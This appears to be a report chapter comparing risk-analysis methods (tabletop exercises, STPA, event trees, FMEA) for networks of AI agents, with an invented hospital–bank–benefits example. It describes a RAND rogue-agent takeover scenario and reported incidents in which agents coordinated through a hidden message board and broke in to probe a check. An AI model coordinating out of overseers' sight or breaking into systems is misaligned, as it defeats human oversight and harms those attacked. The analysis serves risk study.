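A tabletop exercise can reveal unclear authority, missing lines of communication and decisions that nobody has prepared for. RAND's participants, for example, wanted to shut down dangerous machines but weren't sure the government could organise this, because private companies own many of the machines and some manufacturers are abroad. One group noticed that it was relying on telecommunications that the agents had probably compromised.

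Participants in the exercise also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Two groups discussed public messaging, and neither reached a consensus.

RAND's scenario assumed that AI agents had spread through the world's factories in a week, and participants never had to decide whether this could happen. Many of them concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but a large part of the difficulty came from how far RAND had let the agents spread. The groups' agreement is therefore not evidence of how likely such an attack is, and a vivid scenario may distort people's judgement of that likelihood.

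The participants' statements about government capabilities are also opinions, although some came from people with long experience. They said the government's ability to shut down machines was poor, but nobody tested it. A drill with real equipment would provide better evidence.

Four runs are too few to show which capabilities would help most. The participants also differed each time, and RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future participants a way to attribute the attack quickly. If RAND randomly assigned similar groups to play with or without it, and changed nothing else, the comparison would show whether quick attribution changes decisions. It still wouldn't show whether those decisions were better, because RAND's scenario includes no method for calculating their consequences.

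### Backcasting

Some runs included backcasting, in which participants start from an outcome and work backwards to the actions it would have required. RAND asked them what could have prevented the crisis or reduced its effects.

Suppose a benefits office wants to be able to pay every claimant within two days of losing its AI supplier. Planners working backwards from that goal would find that staff need a recent list of claimants and amounts, exported every week, that they can open without the supplier's software. A manager would need authority to pay from the list without new fraud checks, and the law might have to allow some wrongful payments. The first task may therefore be a legal change, which a team that started with the computers could easily overlook.

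An obvious limitation of the method is that the preparations fit the chosen outcome. The weekly list is useful if the AI stops working, but much less so if the AI keeps running and wrongly rejects claims, because staff may not realise they need the list. A preparation can also create a new danger. When RAND's participants discussed shutdown switches for networked machines, they raised concerns about security and civil rights. An intruder who gained control of such a switch could cause the outage it was meant to limit. Some participants suggested building the switches physically into each machine, which would make remote misuse harder but a national shutdown slower.

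### Earlier exercises on sharing information

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already run two AI tabletop exercises in 2024. MeriTalk reports that the first, on 13 June, lasted four hours and included more than 50 AI experts from government agencies and technology companies. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises examined how government, industry and international partners would share information and work together during a security incident involving AI. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for such incidents.

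These exercises had a narrower purpose than RAND's, so their results are easier to act on. If participants can't work out from a draft whom to notify, CISA can rewrite that page. But an information-sharing playbook helps only after someone recognises that there is an incident to report. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff learned of an improvised message board but failed to recognise it as an incident to report.

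An exercise on emergent coordination would therefore have to test whether participants recognise a common crisis, as well as how they respond to it. RAND's participants sat in one meeting and heard the same briefings, so they knew from the start that they faced the same crisis. An organiser could instead put hospital, bank and benefits staff in separate rooms, give each group only its own unexplained refusals and complaints, and time how long it took one group to contact another. The organiser could also note whether anyone thought to call the supplier they shared.

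## Hazard analysis of a network joining a hospital, a payment system and a benefits agency

In a hazard analysis, an engineer starts from a description of how a system should work and looks for ways it could cause harm, whereas the participants in RAND's exercise started from a disaster that had already happened. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents caused by interactions between parts, including accidents in which no part fails.

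The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as their designers intended and disabled the parked cars, and tow trucks had to pull them off the boats.

The following network is invented, as are all its rules and figures. It joins three AI agents:

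- The hospital's agent discharges patients, bills them, and notifies the benefits agency that they have left.
- The bank's fraud agent can freeze outgoing payments from an account. It lifts the freeze when the customer's regular income arrives as usual, or when the customer proves his identity at a branch. It notifies the benefits agency of both freezes and releases.
- The benefits agent uses the discharge and freeze notices to decide on payments to people recovering at home. It never pays into a frozen account.

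### Step 1: losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. This network has four: a patient is injured or dies (L-1), someone can't afford food or rent (L-2), money goes to a thief or to someone not entitled to it (L-3), and private health information leaks (L-4).

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The analyst lists these next, with the losses each could cause:

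- H-1: A person entitled to support has no way to get money for more than two days (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: A patient is at home without the care he needs (L-1).
- H-3: Money leaves an account or the agency without proper authority (L-3).
- H-4: Health details reach an organisation that doesn't need them (L-4).

None of the hazards refers to a particular agent, because that would assume the cause before the analysis had begun. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, negating H-1 gives the constraint that a person entitled to support must always be able to get money within two days.

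### Step 2: who controls what

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller can act on and what feedback it receives. Like an Agentology diagram, it shows how agents influence one another, but it also shows who has authority over whom. In this network no agent has authority over another, so the notices they send each other are information, not commands.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
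|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent | Discharge a patient; send a bill | Whether he paid the bill | Whether his support has started |
| Bank's fraud agent | Freeze or release an account | Account activity; identity checks at branches | Whether he has other money or can reach a branch |
| Benefits agent | Start, hold or stop payments | Discharge and freeze notices | Whether he has money; what would end a freeze |

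The table already shows a problem. H-1 concerns whether a person can get money, and no agent receives feedback about that.

Each controller also has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls and can be wrong. If the benefits agent treats "discharged" as "living at home", it will be wrong about a patient who has moved to a nursing home.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

For each control action, the analyst then asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas say these four types cover every possibility. Each entry has to include the circumstances, because an action that was always unsafe would be left out of the design.

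| Control action | Given | Withheld | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent discharges a patient | He can't manage alone and has no carer (H-2) | He is well enough to leave but still occupies a bed (no hazard listed) | He goes home before his support starts (H-2) | Not applicable |
| Bank's agent freezes an account | It is the only money of an honest customer (H-1) | A thief is emptying it (H-3) | The thief has already emptied it (H-3) | The freeze continues although the suspicious charge was genuine (H-1) |
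| Benefits agent pays support | A thief controls the account (H-3) | The patient has no other income (H-1) | The first payment comes a week after he goes home (H-1, H-2) | Payments stop while he still needs a carer (H-2) |

The entry with no hazard exposes a gap in the first step. Another patient may need that bed, so the analyst should add a fifth hazard, that a patient who needs hospital care can't get it.

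In the bank's row, freezing an account and leaving it open can both be unsafe. STPA shows that the bank's agent needs better feedback to tell when each is unsafe, but it doesn't determine how many honest customers the bank should inconvenience to stop one thief.

The analyst does not delete an entry just because a safeguard exists. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes that the safeguard may fail too.

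### Step 4: causes, including one with no fault

The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about. Some explain why a controller would act wrongly, and others why a correct action might have no effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for these scenarios and a way to check them for gaps, to help analysts who get stuck at this step.

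Take the freeze that continues although the charge was genuine. In one scenario, the customer proves his identity but the branch's message never reaches the fraud agent. In a related one, the bank releases the account but the notice to the benefits agency gets lost, so the agency goes on holding his money. Both scenarios involve an ordinary fault. A third has none:

1. A man whose only income is a weekly benefit goes home after a hip operation. The hospital's agent correctly bills him $900.
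2. The bank's agent detects a large charge from a payee he has never used and freezes his account, as its rules require.
3. The benefits agent approves his support. It also receives the freeze notice, so it holds the new support and his usual benefit.
4. His regular income doesn't arrive, so the bank's agent keeps the freeze. The account stays frozen, so the benefits agent keeps holding the money.

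He could end the freeze at a branch, but he can't walk there, which is the worst-case condition that turns the hazard into a loss.

All three agents have met their specifications. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly. Every message here is true, unlike in the hostel case, where the trouble began with a false conclusion about the woman's contact details.

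The two waiting rules trap him only in combination. If the agency paid into frozen accounts, its payment would end the freeze. If the bank ended every freeze after a day, the agency would then pay. Each organisation could therefore test its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The remedy is to add a constraint that if a freeze blocks a support payment, the person must still receive the money within two days. The agency could meet this constraint by issuing a prepaid card, or the bank could check the person's identity by video call.

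### What FMEA and MAESTRO would miss

Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works through a system one component at a time, listing how each could fail and what would follow. It would find the lost release notice but would probably miss the circular wait, because no component fails. The benefits agent's specification requires it to hold the payment, so the hold is not a failure of that agent, although an analyst might list "holds a payment indefinitely" as one.

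In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set FMEA aside for a similar reason. They consider it less suited to risks that arise between components. Leveson and Thomas go further, reporting that in every comparison STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But Leveson created STPA, and their handbook refers readers to STPA workshops for the evidence, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

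*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, a security framework for examining the vulnerabilities in each layer of an AI agent's design and how the layers interact. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes seven layers, which run from the underlying model up to the agent's links with its surroundings and capture "attack surfaces", the places where an attacker could get in. An analyst using MAESTRO would probably ask whether a thief could forge a release notice so that the agency paid into an account the thief controlled.

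The same analyst could easily miss the case of the patient who goes home before his support starts, since it involves no attacker. An analyst using FMEA might find it if he counted a mistimed notice as a failure. Both methods would probably miss the circular wait. The Cloud Security Alliance has expanded MAESTRO to ten layers, including one for safety. That gives an analyst somewhere to record the circular wait, but he would have to discover it first.

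Automated tools can have the same limitation. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) built a tool that takes a designer's diagram of a system, drawn with standard symbols, and looks up attacks on each part in published catalogues. They tested it by asking people to recreate experts' threat model of a healthcare data platform. Because the catalogues list attacks, they won't include a clash between one bank's rule and one agency's rule.

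### Published applications to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent working inside an AI company. The causes Mylius found ranged from a bug in one function to the conflict between making research progress and keeping it secure. He recommends that companies run a pilot and compare the results with the hazards their current methods identify. Until someone does, it is unclear how much STPA adds to a good informal review.

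Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of its services. The effort was modest, and Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That conclusion is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to analyse a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They used one of the related methods to look for gaps in published plans and found four control actions with no named owner, including pausing a system and reporting an incident. The documents named someone who could expand an AI system's use but nobody with the authority to reduce it. The companies may have assigned owners without disclosing them. Using STPA, they showed how a correct decision to stop an agent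 could come too late, as California alleges happened at OpenAI in September.

Their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for finding harm that builds up from ordinary variation. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught a problem, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken several safeguards. A control diagram would look the same before and after these changes, so FRAM may be better suited than STPA to studying how organisations slowly adjust to one another. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to check whether such a decline was happening.

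Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turn the results of an adapted STPA into rules that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. Each ability is useful, but together they let the agent reschedule a meeting and tell a colleague that the reason is treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. One rule blocks private details from emails, and another requires a notice to every attendee after a change. In a small formal model, an automated checker found leaks only when the rules were absent. They have not yet built software to enforce the rules on working agents. In the invented network, a comparable rule would require every held payment to reach the person by another route within two days.

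*RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for systems trained by trial and error, whose learned behaviour doesn't divide neatly into engineered parts.

Language models can also do some of the analysis, and Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft causal scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

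### The Gradient Institute's six failure modes

The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* starts from a list of six ways groups of agents can fail. Its premise is that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. All six failures could occur in the invented network.

| Failure mode | Example in the invented network |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The hospital's agent misreads $90 as $900, the bank freezes the account and the agency holds the money |
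| Communication failure | "Discharged" means "the bed is free" to one agent and "he is at home" to another |
| Monoculture collapse | All three agents run on one model and misread the same unusual name |
| Conformity bias | The agency treats the freeze as evidence of fraud, and the bank treats the agency's hold as confirmation |
| Deficient theory of mind | The benefits agent doesn't take into account that the bank's agent is waiting for its payment |
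| Mixed motives | Each agent limits its own organisation's losses, and the patient bears the cost |

The institute's example of a communication failure concerns a power cut. An agent managing the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is working but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

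The circular wait fits both of the last two rows. The list could therefore prompt an analyst to look for it, but the analyst would still need to trace what each agent waits for. STPA provides a procedure for this. The institute offers more guidance than STPA on testing, and recommends starting with simulations and exposing the agents to real consequences only gradually.

The institute limited its guidance to agents that one organisation configures and deploys. It left business partnerships and competing organisations to future work, so the guidance does not cover the invented network.

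### When the diagram is incomplete

STPA relies on a diagram, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same sources. These differences are harder to resolve when nobody owns the whole system.

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts that the designers can control. Engineers at the bank and the benefits agency would then each leave the other organization out of their analysis. Because STPA considers worst cases, the bank's engineers might well ask what happens if a customer's income never arrives, but they would have no reason to suspect that the bank's own freeze was stopping it.

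A joint analysis would reveal the loop, but the bank would have to disclose what ends a freeze. A thief who learned this could try to end one by sending a payment that looked like regular income. The organisations would also have to agree on which of them should change. A prepaid card would cost the agency money, and identity checks by video might let more fraud past the bank. A regulator with authority over only one of the organisations could not settle that question alone.

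An analyst can begin with an incomplete diagram, because the later steps show where a controller lacks feedback it needs. Those steps are much less likely to reveal an existing link that nobody drew. Before July 2026, a careful diagram of OpenAI's tests might have shown every agent fetching software from a shared service but omitted the links between agents, which were the important ones.

Checking every possible link soon becomes impractical as agents are added. A network of n agents has n(n − 1) possible one-way links, which is 6 for three agents and 2,450 for fifty, not counting shared stores and suppliers. It takes less work to change one input, such as a discharge date, in a test copy of the network and see whether any agent responds that shouldn't. This can reveal only the links that are active during the test.

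Agents may also create links after the analyst has finished the diagram. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) describes five levels of agency, from systems that follow fixed rules to systems that redesign their own controls and objectives while running. Agents would need much less autonomy than the highest level to make the diagram out of date. The Gradient Institute describes networks in which agents start without full knowledge of the others and have to discover them.

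Suppose the benefits agent is looking for a way to pay the man with the frozen account and finds that the hospital's agent will answer questions about patients. The benefits agent asks for proof of the man's identity and receives his full discharge summary, including his diagnosis. This disclosure is hazard H-4, and it occurs through a link that was not in the diagram.

A partial answer is to list "open a new connection" as a control action and take it through the third step like any other. Opening a connection is unsafe if the other agent may send health records, and so is leaving it open after the case is closed. Rules like those of Doshi and colleagues could then allow approved connections and require a person to confirm the rest. But withholding a connection can also be unsafe. The man might have had his money the same day if the benefits agent could have asked the bank's agent what it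 was waiting for.

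## Whether scenarios can support an estimate of risk

The hazard analysis identified a case in which a man's bank and benefits agency would each wait for the other, but it did not show how many people would be in his position. An analyst can use a scenario to show that a harm is possible, to find weak points in a system, or to estimate how probable the harm is, and each use needs different evidence.

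Showing that a harm is possible requires the least evidence. Each step must be possible, and the steps must be possible together. One real case is enough to show this, and a demonstration can be too. In the shared-store experiment, for example, agents combined their results although no prompt mentioned other agents.

Finding weak points requires an accurate description of the system. If the bank's and the agency's rules are as described, the circular wait exists, however many customers it traps each year. The analyst also needs reason to believe that changing a step would prevent the harm. Engineers can often test this in a copy of the system.

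To estimate the probability of the harm in a scenario, an analyst has to know how often each of the scenario's conditions holds, how the conditions depend on one another, and how many other routes lead to the same harm.

### Six conditions in a row

The usual tool for estimating risk from scenarios is an event tree, which starts from one event and branches at each later point where things could go well or badly. The first large-scale use of event trees was in a study of reactor accidents that American nuclear regulators published in 1975 (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

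Take the woman who moved into a hostel, with a few steps added. She misses her dialysis if all of these happen:

1. The hospital's booking system reports her contact details as unreliable.
2. The identity-checking service passes the report on without checking it.
3. The bank's fraud system freezes her account.
4. The benefits office's system suspends her claim when a payment bounces.
5. The same office's emergency-payment system turns her down.
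6. The hospital's transport system refuses her a free ride.

If the steps are independent, the probability of the whole path is the product of the six.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 53% |

If one analyst gave each step a probability of 0.7 and another gave each step 0.9, they would probably feel that they broadly agreed, since both think every step is likely. Their final estimates would still differ by a factor of more than four.

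Independence is the bigger problem. Perhaps all six systems run on the same underlying model, which gives hostel addresses a bad score. Say this is as likely as not, and nobody outside the supplier knows. If they share the model, each step has a probability of 0.9, and if they don't, each has a probability of 0.5. An analyst who studied any one step would still arrive at 0.7, the average of the two. But the probability of all six is

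½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.27

or 27%, more than double the 12% that comes from multiplying the averages.

The reason is that each step that goes wrong is evidence that the next will too. After five refusals, the chance that the systems share the model rises from 50% to 95%, so the chance of a sixth refusal is 88% instead of 70%. The error also grows with the chain's length. With twelve steps, multiplying the averages gives 1.4%, while the correct figure is 14%.

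Networks of AI systems have many conditions like this, such as a common cloud provider or an unchanged default setting, and the organisations involved often don't know they share them. Dependence can also make the simple product too high. For example, if a first refusal often prompts a nurse to telephone the patient, later refusals become less likely.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this assumption is "rarely justified". They explain that people make it because many pairs of conditions might be related and there is little data on any of them. Six conditions have 15 pairs, and ten have 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which conditions affect the probability of which others, at least requires the analyst to draw the dependence. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so without an extension it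 can't represent a freeze that prolongs a hold, which in turn prolongs the freeze.

Event trees can also understate risk, because each path is only one route to the harm. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of six doubtful steps therefore shows only that one scenario is improbable, not that the harm is.

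### What a clean record proves

Even if hospitals and banks have exchanged data for years without a disaster of this kind, that experience may not be enough to refute such calculations or show that the risk is small.

How small depends on the number of years. If a type of event happens at a constant average rate of r per year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the one for which e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives

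r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If no event occurs in two years of observation, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1.5 events a year. After ten years without an event, the bound falls to about one event every three years. Lowering it to one event a century would take 300 years without an event.

Pooling records from many organisations lowers the bound for each organisation but not for the group. If 50 benefits offices each run an agent for two years without trouble, they provide 100 office-years, so the bound is 3% per office per year. Across all 50 offices, that is 1.5 events a year, the same bound as before. If the offices all rent their agents from one supplier, a single faulty update could affect every office, so they aren't really 50 separate trials.

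The formula also assumes that somebody would notice the event. Hospitals have studied this for ordinary errors. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting systems detected only about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found by reading patients' records. With that detection rate, ten years without a report would be compatible with five events a year:

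3 / (10 × 0.06) = 5

Emergent coordination may be harder to notice than a medication error, since each organisation sees only its own part. The assumption that it occurs at a constant rate is also doubtful, because systems change. An agency that replaced its software last spring has only a few months of incident-free records for the new system, however long it ran the old one.

A single event also leaves the rate very uncertain. After exactly one event in n years, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n, a roughly 220-fold range. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack without instructions, but it is a very poor basis for estimating how often this will happen.

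### How a good story changes a judgement

Without frequencies, people rely on judgement, which scenarios are known to distort. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman split 115 professional forecasters into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension.

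The second group's event can't be more probable than the first group's, because every future with both the invasion and the suspension includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion explains the suspension, which makes the longer story easier to believe, even though each added detail is something else that has to happen. Likewise, someone who has followed the woman in the hostel through six refusals may well find her case more likely than "software errors cause a patient to miss treatment", even though that description covers her case and thousands of others.

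Describing an event in more detail can raise the probability people assign to it, even when the description adds no new condition. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

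Leaving a cause out of a list makes people underestimate its probability. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a final branch for "all other problems", and asked what share of failures fell under each branch. People who saw the full diagram gave the final branch about 8%. Another group saw the diagram with several main branches removed. The final branch should then have received about 47%, because it also had to cover the removed causes, but this group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

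Together these effects make the written scenarios seem more probable than they are and lead people to give little weight to futures nobody wrote down. Someone who wants usable numbers from a scenario exercise could ask participants to estimate the probability of the general harm before telling them the story, or have a separate group estimate it.

The record of scenario planning in business and politics gives little reason to expect better. Its best-known success was at the oil company Shell, where planners had prepared managers for a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. But Shell's story is famous because the scenario came true, and nobody counted the companies whose scenarios didn't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the method more directly by having experts work through alternative futures for countries such as Canada. The exercise made them more open to different outcomes,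 as the method's supporters hope, but the probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

### When separate teams study the same system

A structured method should make the results depend less on any one person's imagination. If it does, two competent teams that analyse the same process should find roughly the same risks.

Shebl and her co-authors tested whether two teams would get similar results from FMEA, a method that examines a process one component or step at a time. The teams, from hospitals in the same English trust, separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Westgard (2012) sets out the results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams disagreed on the five most serious failures, and their total risk scores were 4,518 and 1,165.

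Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' predictions with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents generally expected them about once a year. The teams could still have been right about frequency, since incident reports miss so much.

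FMEA scores are themselves suspect. Teams commonly rate severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A failure rated 3, 8 and 8 and another rated 8, 3 and 8 both score 192. If the severity of each rises by one point, the scores become 256 and 216, and the less severe failure ranks well above the other. The ratings only put failures in order, and an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4, so multiplying them has no clear meaning.

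*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods of identifying risks at a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. The two groups of five were matched by profession and had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work. One group used a version of FMEA for healthcare and listed 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a form of brainstorming based on "what if" questions, and listed 61. Only 17 of the SWIFT group's risks had a full match on the FMEA group's list. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group marked as most serious and worth pursuing had a full match on the SWIFT group's list.

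The overlap between two lists allows a rough estimate of what both missed, by the method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Counting partial matches as half, the SWIFT group found about 32% of the risks on the FMEA group's list. If it also found 32% of all the risks there were, the total is

61 / 0.32 ≈ 190

The two lists together contain about 110 distinct risks, which leaves about 80 that neither group found. The calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to spot. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, so the true total may well be higher.

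The SWIFT session lasted two hours and the FMEA session six, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people or the time. Its most relevant result for networked AI systems is that both groups largely missed the risks that earlier investigations had indicated were the most serious. These arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors, but the diagram covered only work under the clinic's own control. Engineers at the bank and the benefits agency could miss the circular wait for the same reason.

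Members of a team can also disagree more than its final report shows. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, individual ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failures before the team met and agreed on a single set. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists differed significantly in their ratings of how easily 44% of failures could be detected. Using several methods or teams would expose such differences, but 49 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used a single method.

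Chemical engineers have much better data than hospitals, including databases of how often pipes and tanks fail, but their risk estimates can still differ widely. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the estimates of seven expert teams from across Europe for one ammonia storage plant. All seven worked from the same documents and had a chance to visit the site. Their estimates for the rupture of one ten-inch pipe ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Part of the gap came from mundane choices, such as how much pipe to consider (one team took 10 metres, others up to 900) and whether to allow for the pipe being in use for only part of the year.

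The teams agreed much better on which accidents mattered. All seven identified the most important hazards. The six that estimated frequencies all ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident on a common list, and nearly all agreed on the most likely. This makes sense because a team whose failure rates are all ten times too high will still put the accidents in the right order.

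The antibiotic teams disagreed even about the order, but each had drawn up its own list, while the chemical engineers ranked a shared one. Organisations that want to compare risks in a network of AI agents could copy the engineers by having several teams list hazards separately, merging the lists, and asking every team to rank the result. The ranking would show which hazards to examine first. The teams' numerical estimates, including any error margins, would deserve very little trust. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the teams' estimates spanned a significantly wider range than any one team's margin of error.

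### Scenarios as a substitute for frequencies

Defenders of scenarios reasonably reply that they are meant for cases where nobody has frequencies. An insurer who has frequencies can use them and has little need for scenarios. Without frequencies, the alternative is usually to ignore the danger, which amounts to an estimate of zero, and that estimate has even less evidence behind it. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model is useful before anyone puts a number in it, because doing so reveals assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

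If the reply is right, threat models written before July 2026 should have described important features of the attack on Hugging Face. Several from 2025 can be checked for this: the risk factors of Hammond and colleagues, the Gradient Institute's list of failure modes, the welfare and energy scenarios of Darius and colleagues, and RAND's Robot Insurgency. A report on loss of control by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, can also be checked. It focuses on three factors outside the model itself: where people deploy an AI system, what resources and opportunities its surroundings offer it, and what people authorise it to do.

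| Feature of the July attack | Closest earlier warning | What the warning lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A group of agents did things no single agent could | Hammond and colleagues: emergent agency | Any example among advanced AI agents |
| Training had rewarded work done through improvised channels | Hammond and colleagues: selection pressures | The particular habit, which was leaving notes for other agents |
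| Hundreds of agents acted on one untested belief | Gradient Institute: conformity bias and monoculture collapse | The idea that the belief might concern the test itself |
| Agents communicated through a service for fetching software | Darius and colleagues: coordination through a change in the surroundings | A software example; theirs was a traffic light |
| The victim couldn't tell who was behind the attack | RAND: attribution | A company that had not ordered the attack; its suspects were China, terrorists and a rogue agent |
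| Agents turned to one another when their tasks were impossible | No entry in these lists | The trigger |
| Agents broke in to learn about a check that did not exist | No entry in these lists | The motive |

The general mechanisms were predicted reasonably well, but the trigger and the motive were predicted badly. This is roughly what one would expect if scenarios are good for showing what is possible but poor for forecasting.

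But the table overstates how well the threat models anticipated real incidents. Anyone who already knows what happened can find a broad category that fits, and "network effects" or "selection pressures" would fit a great many incidents. The table also omits false alarms, such as RAND's scenario of a week-long takeover of the world's factories. In a stricter test, judges would receive the old lists and descriptions of several incidents, some real and some invented, without being told which were which. If the lists matched the invented incidents just as well, their match with the real ones would be little evidence of foresight.

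An engineer could have used the warnings in June. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether an AI system needs each resource available in its environment, and to consider every action that the resource makes possible. Applying this advice to OpenAI's tests would have led the engineer to ask whether agents, which needed to fetch software from the shared service, also needed to leave anything there that other agents could find. The engineer could have asked that without foreseeing the impossible tasks or imaginary checks, and could then have closed the channel, so the reply holds up for finding weak points.

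Scenarios do not support an estimate of probability. Stix and colleagues expressly decline to estimate how likely theirs are. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had found a message board that agents were sharing, so they no longer needed a scenario to know this was possible. They had to judge whether it was serious enough to justify stopping an expensive run, which they couldn't determine from a list of possible harms.

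### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment, which grew out of the nuclear and space industries, breaks an accident into smaller events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that it assumes engineers can list the ways a system fails in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a pump but much less so for a language model, which works on open-ended tasks and whose errors can be hard to spot in a plausible answer.

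*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of this method for AI systems. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors start from a fixed list of aspects, such as the system's capabilities and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. They then place each risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability, and record their assumptions. Bands reflect the uncertainty better, and a fixed list should make it harder to overlook whole categories of risk. But assessors still have to choose the band, and experts' estimates for the ammonia plant differed widely even though they had failure rates to consult.

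Another approach, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to Murray and others, starts from historical data on a type of harm, such as cyberattacks. Experts estimate how an AI system's benchmark scores would change the probability of each step in a scenario, and a computer runs the scenario many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. To save time, the method's developers have experimented with using language models as experts. These might add very little, because if their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the trading models tested by Ross and colleagues (0.48), 100 simulated experts would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

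Historical data will also become harder to use. Estimating how much AI adds to a risk requires a baseline without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect such baselines to disappear as people use AI for more of their ordinary work. Their agenda, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. It leaves out algorithmic bias, so anyone estimating the risk in the welfare scenario would have to adapt its methods first.

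### Reporting incidents

Jackson and colleagues list several reasons for caution in estimating frequencies from incident reports, the obvious source. Developers may publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. Reports often omit which tools or abilities the AI system used. The usual registers of software vulnerabilities generally don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

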